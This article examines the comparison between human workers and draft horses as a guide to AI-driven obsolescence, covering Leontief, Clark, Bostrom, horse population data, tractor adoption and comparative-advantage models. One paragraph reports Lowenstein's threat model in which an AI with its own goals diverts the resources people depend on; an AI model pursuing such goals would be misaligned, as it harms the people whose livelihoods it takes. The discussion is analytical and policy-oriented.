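# Horses, machines and human work: historical analogies for human obsolescence and what they say about when to act

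## What does the comparison between people and horses claim?

Until the early twentieth century, horses supplied much of the power on farms, in city streets and in armies. Steam railways took over long-distance haulage, but they also brought far more goods and passengers to stations, and horses carried these the rest of the way. Cars, lorries and tractors with internal combustion engines could then do nearly everything that owners kept horses for, and within a few decades most working horses had gone. Economists have compared human workers with horses since at least the 1970s, and people who study artificial intelligence (AI) have since taken up the comparison. In its simplest form, the argument is that people have kept their work through two centuries of new machines, as horses did through one, but could also lose it once a machine arrives that does nearly everything employers pay them for.

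### Basic concepts

A farmer has reason to keep a horse as long as its work is worth more than its upkeep, meaning its feed, shelter and care. For a person, upkeep means subsistence. If *v* is the value of what a worker produces in a year and *u* is a year's upkeep, the worker is economically obsolete when *v* < *u*. A worker can become obsolete in this sense without becoming any less able. A horse in 1950 pulled as hard as a horse in 1900, but its work was worth less because a tractor could do the same work more cheaply.

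Displacement is the loss of particular tasks or jobs to a machine. Whether it leads to obsolescence depends on how the machine changes total demand for the worker's labour. A machine that lowers this demand is a substitute, and one that raises it is a complement. The blog Slate Star Codex reported an economist's example from a 2017 conference on AI at Asilomar, California: the stirrup and the railway increased the number of horses, even though the railway replaced them on long trips, while the car reduced the number. A general substitute is a machine that can do nearly all the tasks for which employers pay a kind of worker, which leaves that worker no other employment to move to.

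Economists have two standard replies to anyone who fears such a machine. One is that the fear rests on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken assumption that the amount of work is fixed. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), the MIT researchers Brynjolfsson and McAfee observed that people who worried about horses in the early 1900s could have been accused of a "lump of equine labor fallacy", yet they would soon have been proved right. The other reply is comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of other output to do that task than its rivals would. This can be true even if a rival does every task better, so the weaker producer always has something worth trading, though the trade may not earn enough to cover its upkeep.

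### Three claims that travel together

People who bring up the horse often run three claims together, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The value claim is that the market price of human labour could fall below the cost of subsistence. If it did, the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, would presumably also shrink a lot.

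The livelihood claim is that people would then go hungry or dwindle in number, as horses did. It also assumes that people have nothing to live on except what they earn by working. Horses owned nothing, and their owners decided how many foals to breed. Pensioners, however, live without paid work, relying on savings, family and the state. The livelihood claim can also come true for some people even if the value claim is false. For example, a loom may ruin a weaver in a decade when wages in general are rising.

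The timing claim is that the change could come too fast to prepare for. The technical part of the timetable depends on parity, the point at which a machine does a task as well as a worker at the same cost, and diffusion, the spread of a usable technology through the economy. The political part depends on safeguards, which are any measures that protect people from the effects of displacement, whether through income and ownership rules, political guarantees or limits on how companies develop AI. Lead time is how long it takes to agree on a safeguard, build it and put it into effect. Warning time is the period between the first clear sign of displacement and serious harm. The timing claim is therefore that warning time could be shorter than lead time. Someone can fully accept the value claim but reject this one if they think the loss of value will be spread over a century, leaving ordinary politics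 plenty of time to respond.

### Leontief's version

Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics for his method of tracing how industries supply one another, made the comparison famous. The earliest firm date for his use of it is 1979. Horses appear twice in Leontief (1979), *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, an article based on his testimony that year to the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress. Brynjolfsson and McAfee give 1983, which is therefore too late. Some accounts point to 1952, when Scientific American (1952) published his essay "Machines and Man" in an issue on automatic control. The essay dealt with technological unemployment, but that doesn't show that it mentioned horses. Another account gives 1966 but names no text.

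He first used horses there to show that rising labour productivity, usually measured as output divided by the number of workers, is no sign that workers' jobs are safe. Suppose a district harvests 1,000 tonnes of grain a year, first with 100 horses and later with ten horses and some tractors. The harvest per horse rises from 10 tonnes to 100, so by this measure the horses become ten times as productive while farmers are getting rid of them. Leontief saw the same thing in telephone exchanges, where calls per operator rise as automatic switchboards spread and become infinite when the last operator leaves.

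Leontief made the fuller argument in 1983, in a chapter for the US National Academy of Engineering that the blog Fabius Maximus reprints. He wrote that for two hundred years machines had taken over physical work while people guided the machines. Guiding them became more demanding, so the demand for labour rose, and wages rose with it. Computers, he argued, take over that job too. They can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, and no general law guarantees that worker a place in another industry, just as none guaranteed new work to horses that had lost theirs in transport and farming.

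Leontief argued that workers could delay automation by accepting lower wages, but only temporarily. He compared this to a farmer cutting his horses' oats, which made them cheaper to keep and could put off buying a tractor. But tractors go on improving without any obvious limit, while rations cannot fall below what keeps a horse alive. He thought human wages could be cut even less. The one faculty he exempted from this argument was creative imagination, though he added that only a few people's imagination ever wins wide recognition.

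This is a value claim, and the 1979 article describes pressure that builds slowly but steadily. Leontief rejected the livelihood claim, provided that governments acted. In the 1983 chapter he warned that the market, left to itself, would deal with surplus people as it had dealt with surplus horses, but he added that people have a say in the matter. He joked that if horses had been able to vote, Congress could have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged the cost to the military budget.

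Leontief spends much of the 1979 article looking for a remedy, and he rejects most of those he considers. Wage cuts would only delay the problem. Favouring labour-intensive methods over machines would slow technical progress and do more damage than the unemployment itself. Investment creates jobs, but each new job requires more of it than before. An additional job that might have taken $10,000 of investment twenty years earlier took $20,000 in 1979, and Leontief expected it to take $50,000 or more in another twenty years. A member of his research team had visited a new copper smelter that cost $450 million and needed fewer than fifty men per shift.

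He recommended shorter hours together with income support. The working week in American manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, and he read this as unemployment that workers had taken voluntarily, as leisure. The decline then stopped, and the normal week was still 41.8 hours in 1977, although machines went on saving labour. He wanted the decline to resume, with expanded social security, unemployment benefit and similar payments to keep family incomes rising. This money had to come from outside wages, he explained in the 1983 chapter, because if employers raised hourly pay to make up for the shorter week, labour would become more expensive and they would automate faster.

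In 1982 Leontief offered a prosperous Iowa farm family as a model of how painless this could be. The family's labour earned perhaps no more than it had fifty years before, but they lived far better because they owned the machinery and collected the income from it. Conversable Economist, a blog that quotes the passage at length, objects that he had picked a family that stayed in farming. Agriculture's share of American workers fell from 25–30% to 2–3% over the same half-century, and roughly nine in ten of the neighbours left farming. The objection is a good one, and it sharpens his point about ownership, since the machines made life easy for the households that owned them.

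### From sharing the proceeds to beating the clock

The economic historian Gregory Clark started from the opposite question, which was why unskilled people had done so well. According to *A Farewell to Alms* (Clark 2006, a draft of the book published in 2007), owners of land and capital typically took half or more of all income in pre-industrial farming societies, but normally take less than a quarter in modern industrial ones. Clark used the horse as an example of what could have happened to unskilled people instead. Horses had only brute strength to offer, and their value in production fell below the cost of their feed. He added that nothing in the record so far ensures that growth will continue to benefit the unskilled as much.

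Textbooks teach that a low enough wage will clear any labour market. Clark agreed that there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but wrote that it did not cover their feed, in a passage quoted in Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. So the value claim requires only that *v* drop below *u*, not that human labour become worthless.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). He described a world in which cheap machine substitutes for people arrive quickly, under light regulation and strong property rights, and wages settle near the price of the machines. In a passage reproduced on the blog Afflictor, he warned that wages below subsistence could lead to starvation and death, and he recalled that many owners sold their obsolete horses to meatpackers. Bostrom makes both the value claim and the livelihood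 claim here, and the second follows from the first for people whose only income is wages.

A year later Brynjolfsson and McAfee took the value claim seriously but resisted the rest. They argued that people differ from horses because they can own capital, vote and revolt, and because they want some services from other people rather than machines. They saw no hurry, since they thought it unlikely that machines would take over from human labour within the next decade. For the time being they recommended education, immigration reform, infrastructure and research, and starting to discuss how to share the output of an economy that needed few workers.

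The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) focuses instead on the reasoning people use to reassure themselves. He credits Clark with the idea and, in a passage preserved by Quotewise, imagines two horses talking as they look at an early car in 1900. One is worried. The other tells it not to be a Luddite, because horses have more and better jobs than ever, even though steam engines took their industrial jobs and trains took the stagecoaches. If the new engine catches on, it says, there will be new jobs for horses that nobody has imagined yet. The second horse is right about the history, but it wrongly treats machines that each replaced horses in only some jobs as evidence about what a general substitute would do.

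Andy Jones, who works at the AI company Anthropic, gave a talk in the summer of 2025, published that December, that centred on how suddenly obsolescence can come. By then, people making the comparison had a specific technology in mind, artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do nearly all the mental work people do, though definitions differ. Leontief's advice to spread the work and supplement wages is much the same whether obsolescence is twenty years away or a hundred. But for someone who expects AGI soon, the pressing question is whether any such scheme could be ready in time.

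The historian Matthew Lowenstein takes the comparison further still. In Leontief's version, people own the tractors and other people lose their jobs to them, but in an interview with the Hoover Institution, Lowenstein put AI in the position of the horse's human owner. He points out that people were fond of horses, but not fond enough to give up huge areas of land for ever to grow their feed, and that an AI with goals of its own would have the same incentive to put the resources people live on to other uses. He concludes that governments should think about drastically slowing or halting work on advanced AI. Unlike the labour-market version, his argument requires that AI systems will pursue goals of their own and control resources. If they do, that would undermine Leontief's remedy, which relies on voters being able to direct what the machines produce.

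### What an analogy can establish

The comparison with horses is strongest when used to show that lasting technological unemployment is possible. A common argument says it is not, because machines lower costs and therefore prices, and consumers spend what they save on other things, which creates work for those displaced. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* asks why this would not also apply to the oats, apples and grooming that a horse needs. The argument as stated doesn't depend on the workers being human, so if it were sound, displaced horses would have found other work. Anyone relying on it must therefore add a premise about what sets human workers apart. There are several candidates, and some of them may well be true.

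The comparison can also suggest a mechanism to look for. The machines that replaced horses could also do the other jobs horses might have moved into, and a horse could not work for less than the cost of its upkeep. One can check separately whether each condition holds for people, since the answer for one does not settle the other.

The comparison between people and horses cannot be used to estimate how likely human obsolescence is, because the horse is a single case that writers chose for how it ended. Estimating a frequency from history would require a list of every kind of worker that had ever faced a new machine, including the many human trades that shrank while their members found other work, and a way to decide which cases resemble AI. The comparison cannot be used to predict a date either, because the timing of the horse's decline depended on engines, roads and farms, and does not carry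 over to software. In 1982, Leontief expected unemployment to rise steadily. Conversable Economist points out that it did not, and the comparison with horses gave him no way to determine whether his mechanism was wrong or his forecast was merely early.

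## What happened to the horses, and how long did it take?

American cities lost almost nine in ten of their horses between 1910 and 1925. American farms took about forty years to lose the same share, after a century in which railways spread and the number of farm horses kept rising. Popular accounts tend to merge the two declines and often get the dates wrong.

### Canals, railways and the growing demand for horses

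A horse can pull about fifty times as much weight in a barge as in a cart. When canal building took off in England around 1750, some people expected carriers to need far fewer horses. But cheap transport brought so much new traffic that the country as a whole seems to have needed at least as many horses as before.

Railways quickly wiped out some horse work. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, before the railway opened, and only one did three years later. But short hauls to and from stations created more horse work than the railways had replaced. The historian F. M. L. Thompson, quoted in the blog post *horse drawn society* (2008), compared railways without carts and carriages to "stranded whales". English transport employed about four times as many horses in 1901 as in 1851.

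Horse prices also rose. The London and South Western Railway paid £44 10s for a horse in 1867 and £54 17s for the same type in 1872, an increase of 23%. Horses should have become cheaper if railways had left them only a shrinking share of their old work. Private owners also bought more vehicles. Between 1840 and 1870, the number of heavy carriages in Britain rose from 30,000 to 120,000, and the number of light two-wheelers increased sixfold. Private ownership of these vehicles then fell slightly, from 14 people in every thousand in 1870 to 12 in 1902, when very few people had cars.

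On American farms the number of horses and mules rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 21.5 million in 1900. *David Edgerton* (2008), a blog post about the historian, points out that these farms were already highly mechanised, but horses pulled the machines. Steam engines were also tried in the fields but mostly failed. According to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* (William White, 2008), steam traction engines weighed more than 30,000 pounds (about 14 tonnes) with the boiler empty. They got stuck in all but the driest soils, and they could explode. American makers built fewer than 2,000 a year in the 1890s, and farmers added animal power faster than steam power.

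### City horses went first

The number of working horses in Britain peaked in 1901. Clark puts the number in England at 3.25 million that year and under 2 million by 1924. Farm horses declined far less. Vision of Britain, a website of historical statistics, gives 1.09 million horses in agricultural use in 1901 and 0.78 million in 1931. So farms lost about 300,000 horses in thirty years, while the total fell by at least 1.25 million in twenty-three. The two counts may not cover exactly the same area, but the gap is so large that most of the early loss must have happened off the farm. Part of that loss came from the First World War, in which Britain lost more than 484,000 horses.

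The United States had about 3.45 million non-farm horses in 1910. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) cites a government estimate that this number fell to 2.13 million by 1920 and to 380,000 by 1925, a loss of 89% in fifteen years. It also reports that non-farm animals ate the output of 14 million acres of cropland in 1915 but only 2 million in 1930. City horses mostly pulled vehicles along roads, which lorries could do as soon as they were cheap and reliable enough. Farm horses did many different jobs, and no single machine could yet do them all.

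While horses were disappearing from cities, the number on farms was still growing. The combined total was about 27.5 million animals in 1910 and 27.3 million in 1920, so anyone watching only the national total would have seen almost no change.

### The farm counts and the popular dates

The table below covers horses and mules together, on farms only. Most of the counts come from the agricultural censuses that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) publishes for the 48 contiguous states. The 1915 and 1960 counts come from *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby 2007). The 1959 and 1960 figures belong to different series, which probably explains the small rise between them. The tractor column is from Olmstead and Rhode.

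| Year | Horses and mules on farms (millions) | Share of 1920 count | Farms with a tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 | 85% | – |
| 1910 | 24.0 | 95% | – |
| 1915 | 26.5 | 105% | – |
| 1920 | 25.2 | 100% | 3.6% |
| 1925 | 22.1 | 88% | 7.4% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 75% | 13.5% |
| 1935 | 16.7 | 66% | – |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 55% | 23.1% |
| 1945 | 11.6 | 46% | 34.2% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 30% | 46.9% |
| 1954 | 4.1 | 16% | 60.1% |
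| 1959 | 2.9 | 12% | 72.3% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 12% | – |

The number of horses and mules on farms peaked between censuses, at 26.7 million in 1918, according to Olmstead and Rhode. Horses alone seem to have peaked slightly earlier. David Edgerton gives 1915, with more than 21 million. This difference is one reason popular accounts disagree about the date.

In his 2025 talk, Jones said that 90% of American horses vanished between 1930 and 1950. The number on farms fell by 60% in those years, and city horses don't explain the difference, because nearly all of them had gone before 1930. The number on farms did fall by about 90%, but that took from 1918 to about 1960. The number in cities also fell by about 90%, in less than 20 years, but a generation earlier than Jones said.

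Bostrom wrote that 2 million horses were left by the early 1950s. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a Department of Agriculture report (Csorba, 1959), gives annual figures of 7.0 million horses and mules in 1951, 5.4 million in 1953 and still 3.3 million in 1958. Bostrom may have left out mules, but that probably would not explain the whole difference, since nearly twice as many farms had horses as had mules in 1950.

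Jones's point about suddenness still stands after the dates are corrected. The number of animals on farms fell by 25% in the 1920s and 26% in the 1930s, then by 45% in the 1940s and 59% in the 1950s. Someone in 1940 who expected the losses to continue at the pace of the previous twenty years would have predicted about 7.8 million animals in 1960, but there were 3.1 million.

Not every country followed the American timetable. David Edgerton notes that Finland's horse population peaked only in the 1950s, because loggers were still using horses.

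### Why tractors took so long

The first petrol tractors went on sale in 1902. They weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds and were good for ploughing, breaking up ploughed soil and driving stationary machinery by a belt. Ploughing took more power than any other job, and White explains that farmers often kept one or two extra horses just for that. A farmer with one of these tractors could sell the extra horses but still needed the rest of the team.

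Cultivating was the main obstacle. Maize and cotton need weeding several times while they grow, and the early machines were too heavy and too low to drive between the rows without crushing the crop. Henry Ford began to mass-produce the much smaller and cheaper Fordson in 1917 and cut its price from $625 to $395 in 1922, but it still could not cultivate these crops.

International Harvester solved this with the Farmall, which had high ground clearance and small front wheels. Olmstead and Rhode date it to 1924, while White puts its wide release in 1925, after a 1923 test in Texas. The Farmall could plough, mow and cultivate, and it was among the first tractors with a power take-off, a rotating shaft that carries power directly from the engine to the implement behind the tractor. General-purpose tractors of this kind made up 38% of sales in 1935 and 85% in 1940.

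Smaller improvements let tractors take over other jobs. Tractors on steel wheels were poor at hauling, so farmers kept horses for that. Rubber tyres arrived in 1932, and within six years manufacturers were fitting them to 95% of new tractors. The tyres increased pulling efficiency by as much as half in some uses, and they let farmers drive between distant fields. Better air filters also helped. Roy Bainer, an early tractor owner who became a leading agricultural engineer, recalled that without them his engines lost power and needed valve repairs within a year. In 1934 International Harvester began selling a small, cheap tractor for farms that had only one horse or mule to replace.

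Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses. Yet farms still had more than 11 million horses and mules in 1945. The Depression had held back tractor sales, and the government limited tractor production during the Second World War.

For much of this period, farmers used both draft animals and tractors. In 1940, 53% of farms had horses or mules but no tractor, 19% had both, and fewer than 5% had a tractor and no animals, so about four-fifths of tractor owners still kept horses or mules. Farms with only tractors did not clearly outnumber those with both until 1954, when the shares were 38% and 20%.

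Farms also had to change to suit the tractor. Leaving one idle was expensive, so owners of small farms often ploughed their neighbours' fields for a fee, and others took on more land. In a 1916 survey in Illinois, about a third of the owners who called their tractors profitable had enlarged their farms, by an average of 120 acres.

### Cheap horses, cheap labour and the South

Horses remained in use partly because they got cheaper. Once a horse exists, its owner will sell it for whatever it can fetch, and by 1925 the inflation-adjusted price of a grown horse was less than half what it had been in 1915. Feed got cheaper too. Olmstead and Rhode argue that so many studies found little difference in cost between horses and tractors because the cost of using horses was falling to match that of tractors.

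Farmers in the South gained most from low horse prices. Only 1.3% of farms in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi had tractors in 1925. But horse prices there had already halved since 1920, because northern farms and cities were getting rid of their animals. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped the horses they took as trade-ins to the southern market to reduce the local supply. Mules lasted longest in the South. Along the southern Atlantic coast, the share of farms with mules rose from 41% in 1910 to 53% in 1940, by which time the national number of horses and mules had almost halved.

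In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), the economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri model farmers who always choose the cheaper method and face no obstacles to switching. Tractors still spread about as slowly in the model as they did in reality. One reason is that tractors kept improving. The more important reason is that horses require more human labour than tractors, so farming with horses became unprofitable only when wages rose.

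There is good evidence that horses needed a lot of human labour. The Department of Agriculture estimated that in 1944 tractors were saving 1.7 billion hours of farm work a year, including 760 million hours previously spent looking after the animals. Csorba observed that work animals survived best in the South-East, where labour was relatively cheap.

It is less clear how much of the delay wages explain. Olmstead and Rhode analysed 48 states in eight years between 1920 and 1959, measuring adoption as the logarithm of the ratio of farms with tractors to farms without. The fall in tractor and fuel costs relative to wages accounted for about 22% of the rise in adoption, and larger farms for about 8%. Most of the rest was a nationwide change over time, which they attributed largely to better machines and the spread of information. But a change that affects every state at once is hard to attribute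 to any one cause, so their result does not rule out a bigger role for wages. On either account, keeping horses in 1930 could have been a sensible choice, so slow adoption is not in itself evidence that farmers were stubborn.

### Breeders gave up first

The number of horses doesn't reliably show when people lost confidence in them, because a horse works for years after someone decides to breed it. Olmstead and Rhode therefore treated horses as capital equipment and asked when people stopped investing in new ones.

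They borrowed a measure from finance called Tobin's q, which is the market price of an asset divided by the cost of producing another one. If a grown horse sells for $150 and costs $100 to rear, the ratio is 1.5 and breeding is profitable. If the price drops to $80, the ratio is 0.8 and buying a grown horse is cheaper than rearing one.

A 1912 government survey measured the cost of raising a colt to the age of three in different parts of the country. Estimates of rearing costs for later years combine that survey with yearly prices for grain, hay, labour, land and credit. From 1914 to 1960, a lasting 10% fall in the ratio went with a fall of roughly 7% to 9% in the number of colts per animal, allowing for a delay of up to three years.

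Breeding collapsed early. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys, which sire mules) peaked around 1915 and had typically fallen by more than two-thirds ten years later. The Department of Agriculture warned in its 1931 yearbook that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to maintain the population. By the mid-1920s, horses made up 15% to 30% of new investment in farm power, although 84% of farms still had horses or mules and only 7% had a tractor.

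The headcount lagged because the existing animals grew older. Their average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. The number of animals old enough to work peaked in 1923, five years after the total did, as the last large generations of colts grew up.

This is strong evidence that the market had turned by the mid-1920s, at least fifteen years before most farms could manage without horses. It is less clear whether anyone could have recognized this at the time. Breeders had also cut back sharply when horse prices fell in the mid-1890s, and horse numbers then rose to a record. Farm prices crashed again in 1920 and 1921, so a breeder might reasonably have expected another recovery, and registrations did pick up somewhat in the 1930s. The collapse in breeding on its own looked much like an ordinary slump, but in the 1920s, unlike the 1890s, farmers were putting most of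 their new money into another source of power.

### Assurances and resistance

In 1915 International Harvester, which sold tractors, told farmers in its sales book *Farm Power* that "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs. That year the magazine *Prairie Farmer* presented the tractor as a way to spare horses the heaviest work and keep them in better condition. Both were recommending tractors, and their assurances would have appealed to customers who owned horses and didn't want to part with them.

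They described the machines of 1915 fairly. They even got the order right, since Csorba found that by the late 1950s the remaining work animals mainly pulled light implements such as planters and cultivators. They were wrong only to say "always", because even the light jobs were nearly gone by then. In 1956 about a third of farms used a horse or mule for at least one day's work, but two-thirds of those farms used them for fewer than ten days all year.

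The horse trade tried to slow the change. Between the wars, the Horse Association of America argued that farmers could breed their own horses and grow the feed, but had to buy tractors and fuel. It blamed this loss of self-sufficiency for many of the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s. Horse advocates also complained that banks would accept a tractor as security for a loan but refuse a team of horses.

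Olmstead and Rhode think the association is exaggerated. Even in 1955, buying, fuelling and repairing tractors made up only about 6% of farmers' spending on production and living, and many farmers with horses had also had to buy animals and supplies. Tractor owners also depended less on hired workers. But tractors probably did hurt farmers through crop prices. In 1915 horses and mules ate the output of 93 million acres of cropland. As the animals disappeared, farmers used that land to grow food and fibre for people, which almost certainly lowered crop prices during the interwar years. An individual farmer could not prevent this by keeping his horses, because his few acres made no difference to the price.

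### What became of the animals

Bostrom's remark that owners sold unwanted horses to meatpackers is true mainly of the last stage of the decline. In 1940 the number of horses and mules on farms fell by 314,000, and federally inspected plants slaughtered about 19,000. Slaughter rose quickly after the war and peaked at 357,000 animals in 1952. From 1948 to 1958 it equalled about 40% of the yearly decline in numbers, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food.

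Csorba's percentages overstate the role of slaughter. His figure for animals "disappearing" is the net fall in the count from one year to the next, so it leaves out every animal that died and was replaced by a foal. The figures also omit slaughterhouses without federal inspection, which undercounts the animals slaughtered. Still, for the first twenty years or so, the population seems to have shrunk mainly because old horses died and breeders did not replace them. Many farmers were attached to their horses and kept them after buying a tractor.

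The number of horses in America has recovered since its low point, which Kilby places in the 1950s. Kilby reports that a survey by the American Horse Council, a lobbying body with an interest in a high figure, counted 9.2 million horses in 2003. A government estimate for 1999 was 5.3 million, including mules and donkeys, but Kilby thinks the higher number is closer to the truth. Britain had more than 3 million horses in late Victorian times and now has well under a million, according to *Changes through the ages* (Austen, 2024), an article in the magazine *Horse & Hound*. In both countries people now keep horses almost entirely for sport and leisure, and pay for the feed out of other income.

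## Why could horses not keep their work by becoming cheaper, and could people?

Horses did become cheaper to buy and feed, but this only delayed their replacement by tractors. People's prospects seem better under trade theory, because even a worker who does everything worse than a machine has a comparative advantage in something. Many economists rely on this when they argue that people will keep their jobs however capable AI becomes.

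### The argument from comparative advantage

Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, reviewed two centuries of worry about machines and judged permanent mass unemployment very unlikely. They argued that scarcities will remain, above all of time, so the law of comparative advantage "strongly suggests that most workers will still have useful tasks". They also called it nonsensical to predict that machines will have both an absolute and a comparative advantage in every activity. Their logic is sound, because comparative advantage depends on ratios, and a machine that is relatively better at hauling must be relatively worse at something else.

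But a useful task may not pay enough to live on, and the same article acknowledges that some classes of workers may need redistribution to top up their wages. Equitable Growth replaced "workers" with "horses" in the sentence about useful tasks and remarked that someone could have written the altered version a century earlier.

The economics blogger Noah Smith makes the most detailed case that people could keep their work, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may one day do every job better than people. His starting point is a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs him to type, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on deals. The arrangement makes sense because the venture capitalist's time is limited. Smith argues that AI is similarly limited by computing power, which human brains don't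 use.

Smith's main example is a doctor. Suppose some amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour-long medical appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same compute could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering, its owner would lose $1,000 by using it as a doctor. The human keeps the job, although the AI is five times better at it. Smith adds that an economy made very rich by AI might pay the human doctor $2,000 for an appointment. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* also relies on people and AI having different limits, time for people and compute for AI.

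When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called this outcome possible, not certain. It requires something that limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. He thinks compute may be such a limit because chip factories are hard to build, with the cost of one doubling every four years. Energy isn't, because people need it too, so he favours laws to stop data centres taking too much energy and land from people.

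### One horse, one tractor and three acres

An essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, uses an example to show why comparative advantage didn't save the horse. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing because it gives up only 5 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up 10.

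Suppose a farmer has one of each, needs to plough three acres a day, and can sell any hauling he has time for.

| Arrangement | Ploughing done | Hauling left to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor alone | 3 acres | 20 ton-miles |
| Tractor ploughs, horse hauls | 3 acres | 25 ton-miles |
| Horse ploughs 1 acre, tractor does the rest | 3 acres | 30 ton-miles |

The horse adds 5 ton-miles if it hauls and 10 if it ploughs. The farmer can therefore use comparative advantage to decide which work to give the horse, but it is worth keeping only if what it adds is worth more than its upkeep. If haulage sells for 20 cents a ton-mile and the horse costs $1.60 a day to keep (both prices are invented), a horse that ploughs adds $2 a day and is worth keeping. If competition from lorries then cuts the price of haulage to 10 cents, the horse adds only $1 and the farmer gets rid of it, even though its comparative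 advantage in ploughing hasn't changed.

A tractor works an acre in a fifth of a day, so the horse's work is worth a fifth of a day of tractor time. The horse can earn its $1.60 only if a day of tractor time is worth at least $8. It may well be worth that much while tractors are scarce, and this shortage protects the horse. But if manufacturers can supply tractor time for $5 a day, they will keep building tractors until the price falls close to that, and the horse's work will be worth only about $1.

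There is a similar limit on what Smith's doctor can charge. If five appointments with her can replace one with the AI, she can charge at most a fifth as much per appointment as the compute for an AI appointment costs. If the price of that compute dropped to $100, she could charge at most $20.

Smith answers that comparative advantage still matters at any level of abundance, because a richer society wants more from AI, which raises the value of compute in its best uses. He is right about demand, but the price of compute also depends on supply. Tractors got cheaper even while farmers were buying more of them.

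Compute is still scarce, but AI needs less and less of it for a given task. *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of reports from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. That estimate comes from tests of maths, science and games of skill, so it may not apply to whole jobs. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a leading model at once, or billions of copies of efficient open models. The first range is small next to a world workforce of more than three billion, even though software can work around the clock. Smith's limit may therefore protect many workers for some years, but it weakens whenever AI can do the same work with less compute.

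### Cheaper feed

The doctor could live on $20 appointments if AI had also made everything she buys cheaper. Horses did become cheaper to feed, because tractors reduced the demand for feed and made it easier to grow. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that hay prices fell by half between 1910 and 1930. One reader of the essay asked why cheaper feed had not kept horses in work, since they could still pull as hard as ever.

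Cheaper feed could not keep horses in work, partly because feed was only part of the cost of keeping a horse. Suppose that half of the $1.60 went on feed and half on shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time. Halving the price of feed would cut upkeep to $1.20, which is still more than the $1 the horse's work is now worth. Free feed would keep this horse in work, but only until the price of haulage fell below 8 cents.

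Smith also thinks food mattered less than two other costs, the urban land taken up by stables and the human time spent looking after horses. He says horses lost because cars and lorries made better use of both. There was no reason for either cost to fall when hay became cheaper. The hours of animal care that tractors saved on farms support his point about time.

Horses may also have become less productive. Another reader pointed out that towns rebuilt their roads for cars and removed the places to tie up a horse. The same could happen to a person whose job is mostly dealing with colleagues. If AI systems replaced 99% of those colleagues, she might get much less done without having lost any ability.

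Some of the costs that put horses out of work have no close equivalent for people. Grooms had to be paid human wages, which were rising while the value of horses' work fell. People also need care, from nurses and teachers for example, but if human wages in general fell, that care would presumably get cheaper too, and AI might provide much of it. The essay accepts that AI could cut the cost of living more broadly than tractors cut the cost of keeping a horse, and that this weakens the comparison.

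Land and energy are closer equivalents. People can't do without them, and data centres need them too. Smith describes a scenario in which the owners of AI bid up energy prices until ordinary people can't afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food. There are milder precedents. Farms use most of the water in the Colorado River, which has sometimes left nearby households short. Some historians also think that growing cash crops for distant buyers worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century. Smith expects most governments to step in before AI causes anything comparable.

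Cheaper goods therefore help people only to the extent that prices fall as fast as wages. That is plausible for anything AI can make with little more than compute, but much less so for housing in desirable places, or for food if farmland has other profitable uses.

### A model of wages and capital

Tools are another cost that cheap food doesn't reduce. A poet needs little besides food, but most workers need equipment, and whoever pays for it could spend the money on a fully automated process instead. The author of the LessWrong essay set out a small model of this choice in the discussion below it. Total output is:

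Y = A_h · L^a · K_h^(1−a) + A_r · K_r

The first term is what people produce with labour L and equipment K_h. The second term is what machines produce on their own, using capital K_r. A_h and A_r measure how productive each method is. The exponent a, which is between 0 and 1, equals the share of human-assisted output that goes to wages.

Owners put their capital wherever it earns most. An extra unit earns A_r in automated production and (1−a) · A_h · (L/K_h)^a alongside people. If both methods are in use, capital moves between them until these two returns are equal, which fixes the amount of equipment per worker:

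K_h/L = [(1−a) · A_h/A_r]^(1/a)

In a competitive market the wage *w* equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a · A_h · (K_h/L)^(1−a). Putting the amount of equipment per worker into this gives:

w ∝ A_h^(1/a) / A_r^((1−a)/a)

So better automated production lowers wages even though nobody has become worse at their job, because it draws equipment away from them. In growth rates, where g_h and g_r are the yearly growth of A_h and A_r:

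growth of w = [g_h − (1−a) · g_r] / a

Wages avoid falling only if A_h grows at least (1−a) times as fast as A_r. With the conventional value a = 2/3, human-assisted production has to improve at least a third as fast as automated production. Suppose A_h grows by 1.5% a year and A_r by 10%. A_h would need to grow by 3.3% a year to keep wages steady, so wages fall by about 2.75% a year and halve in about 25 years. A worker whose wage starts at four times the cost of subsistence would reach subsistence after about 50 years. Equipment per worker shrinks much faster, halving roughly every five and a half years.

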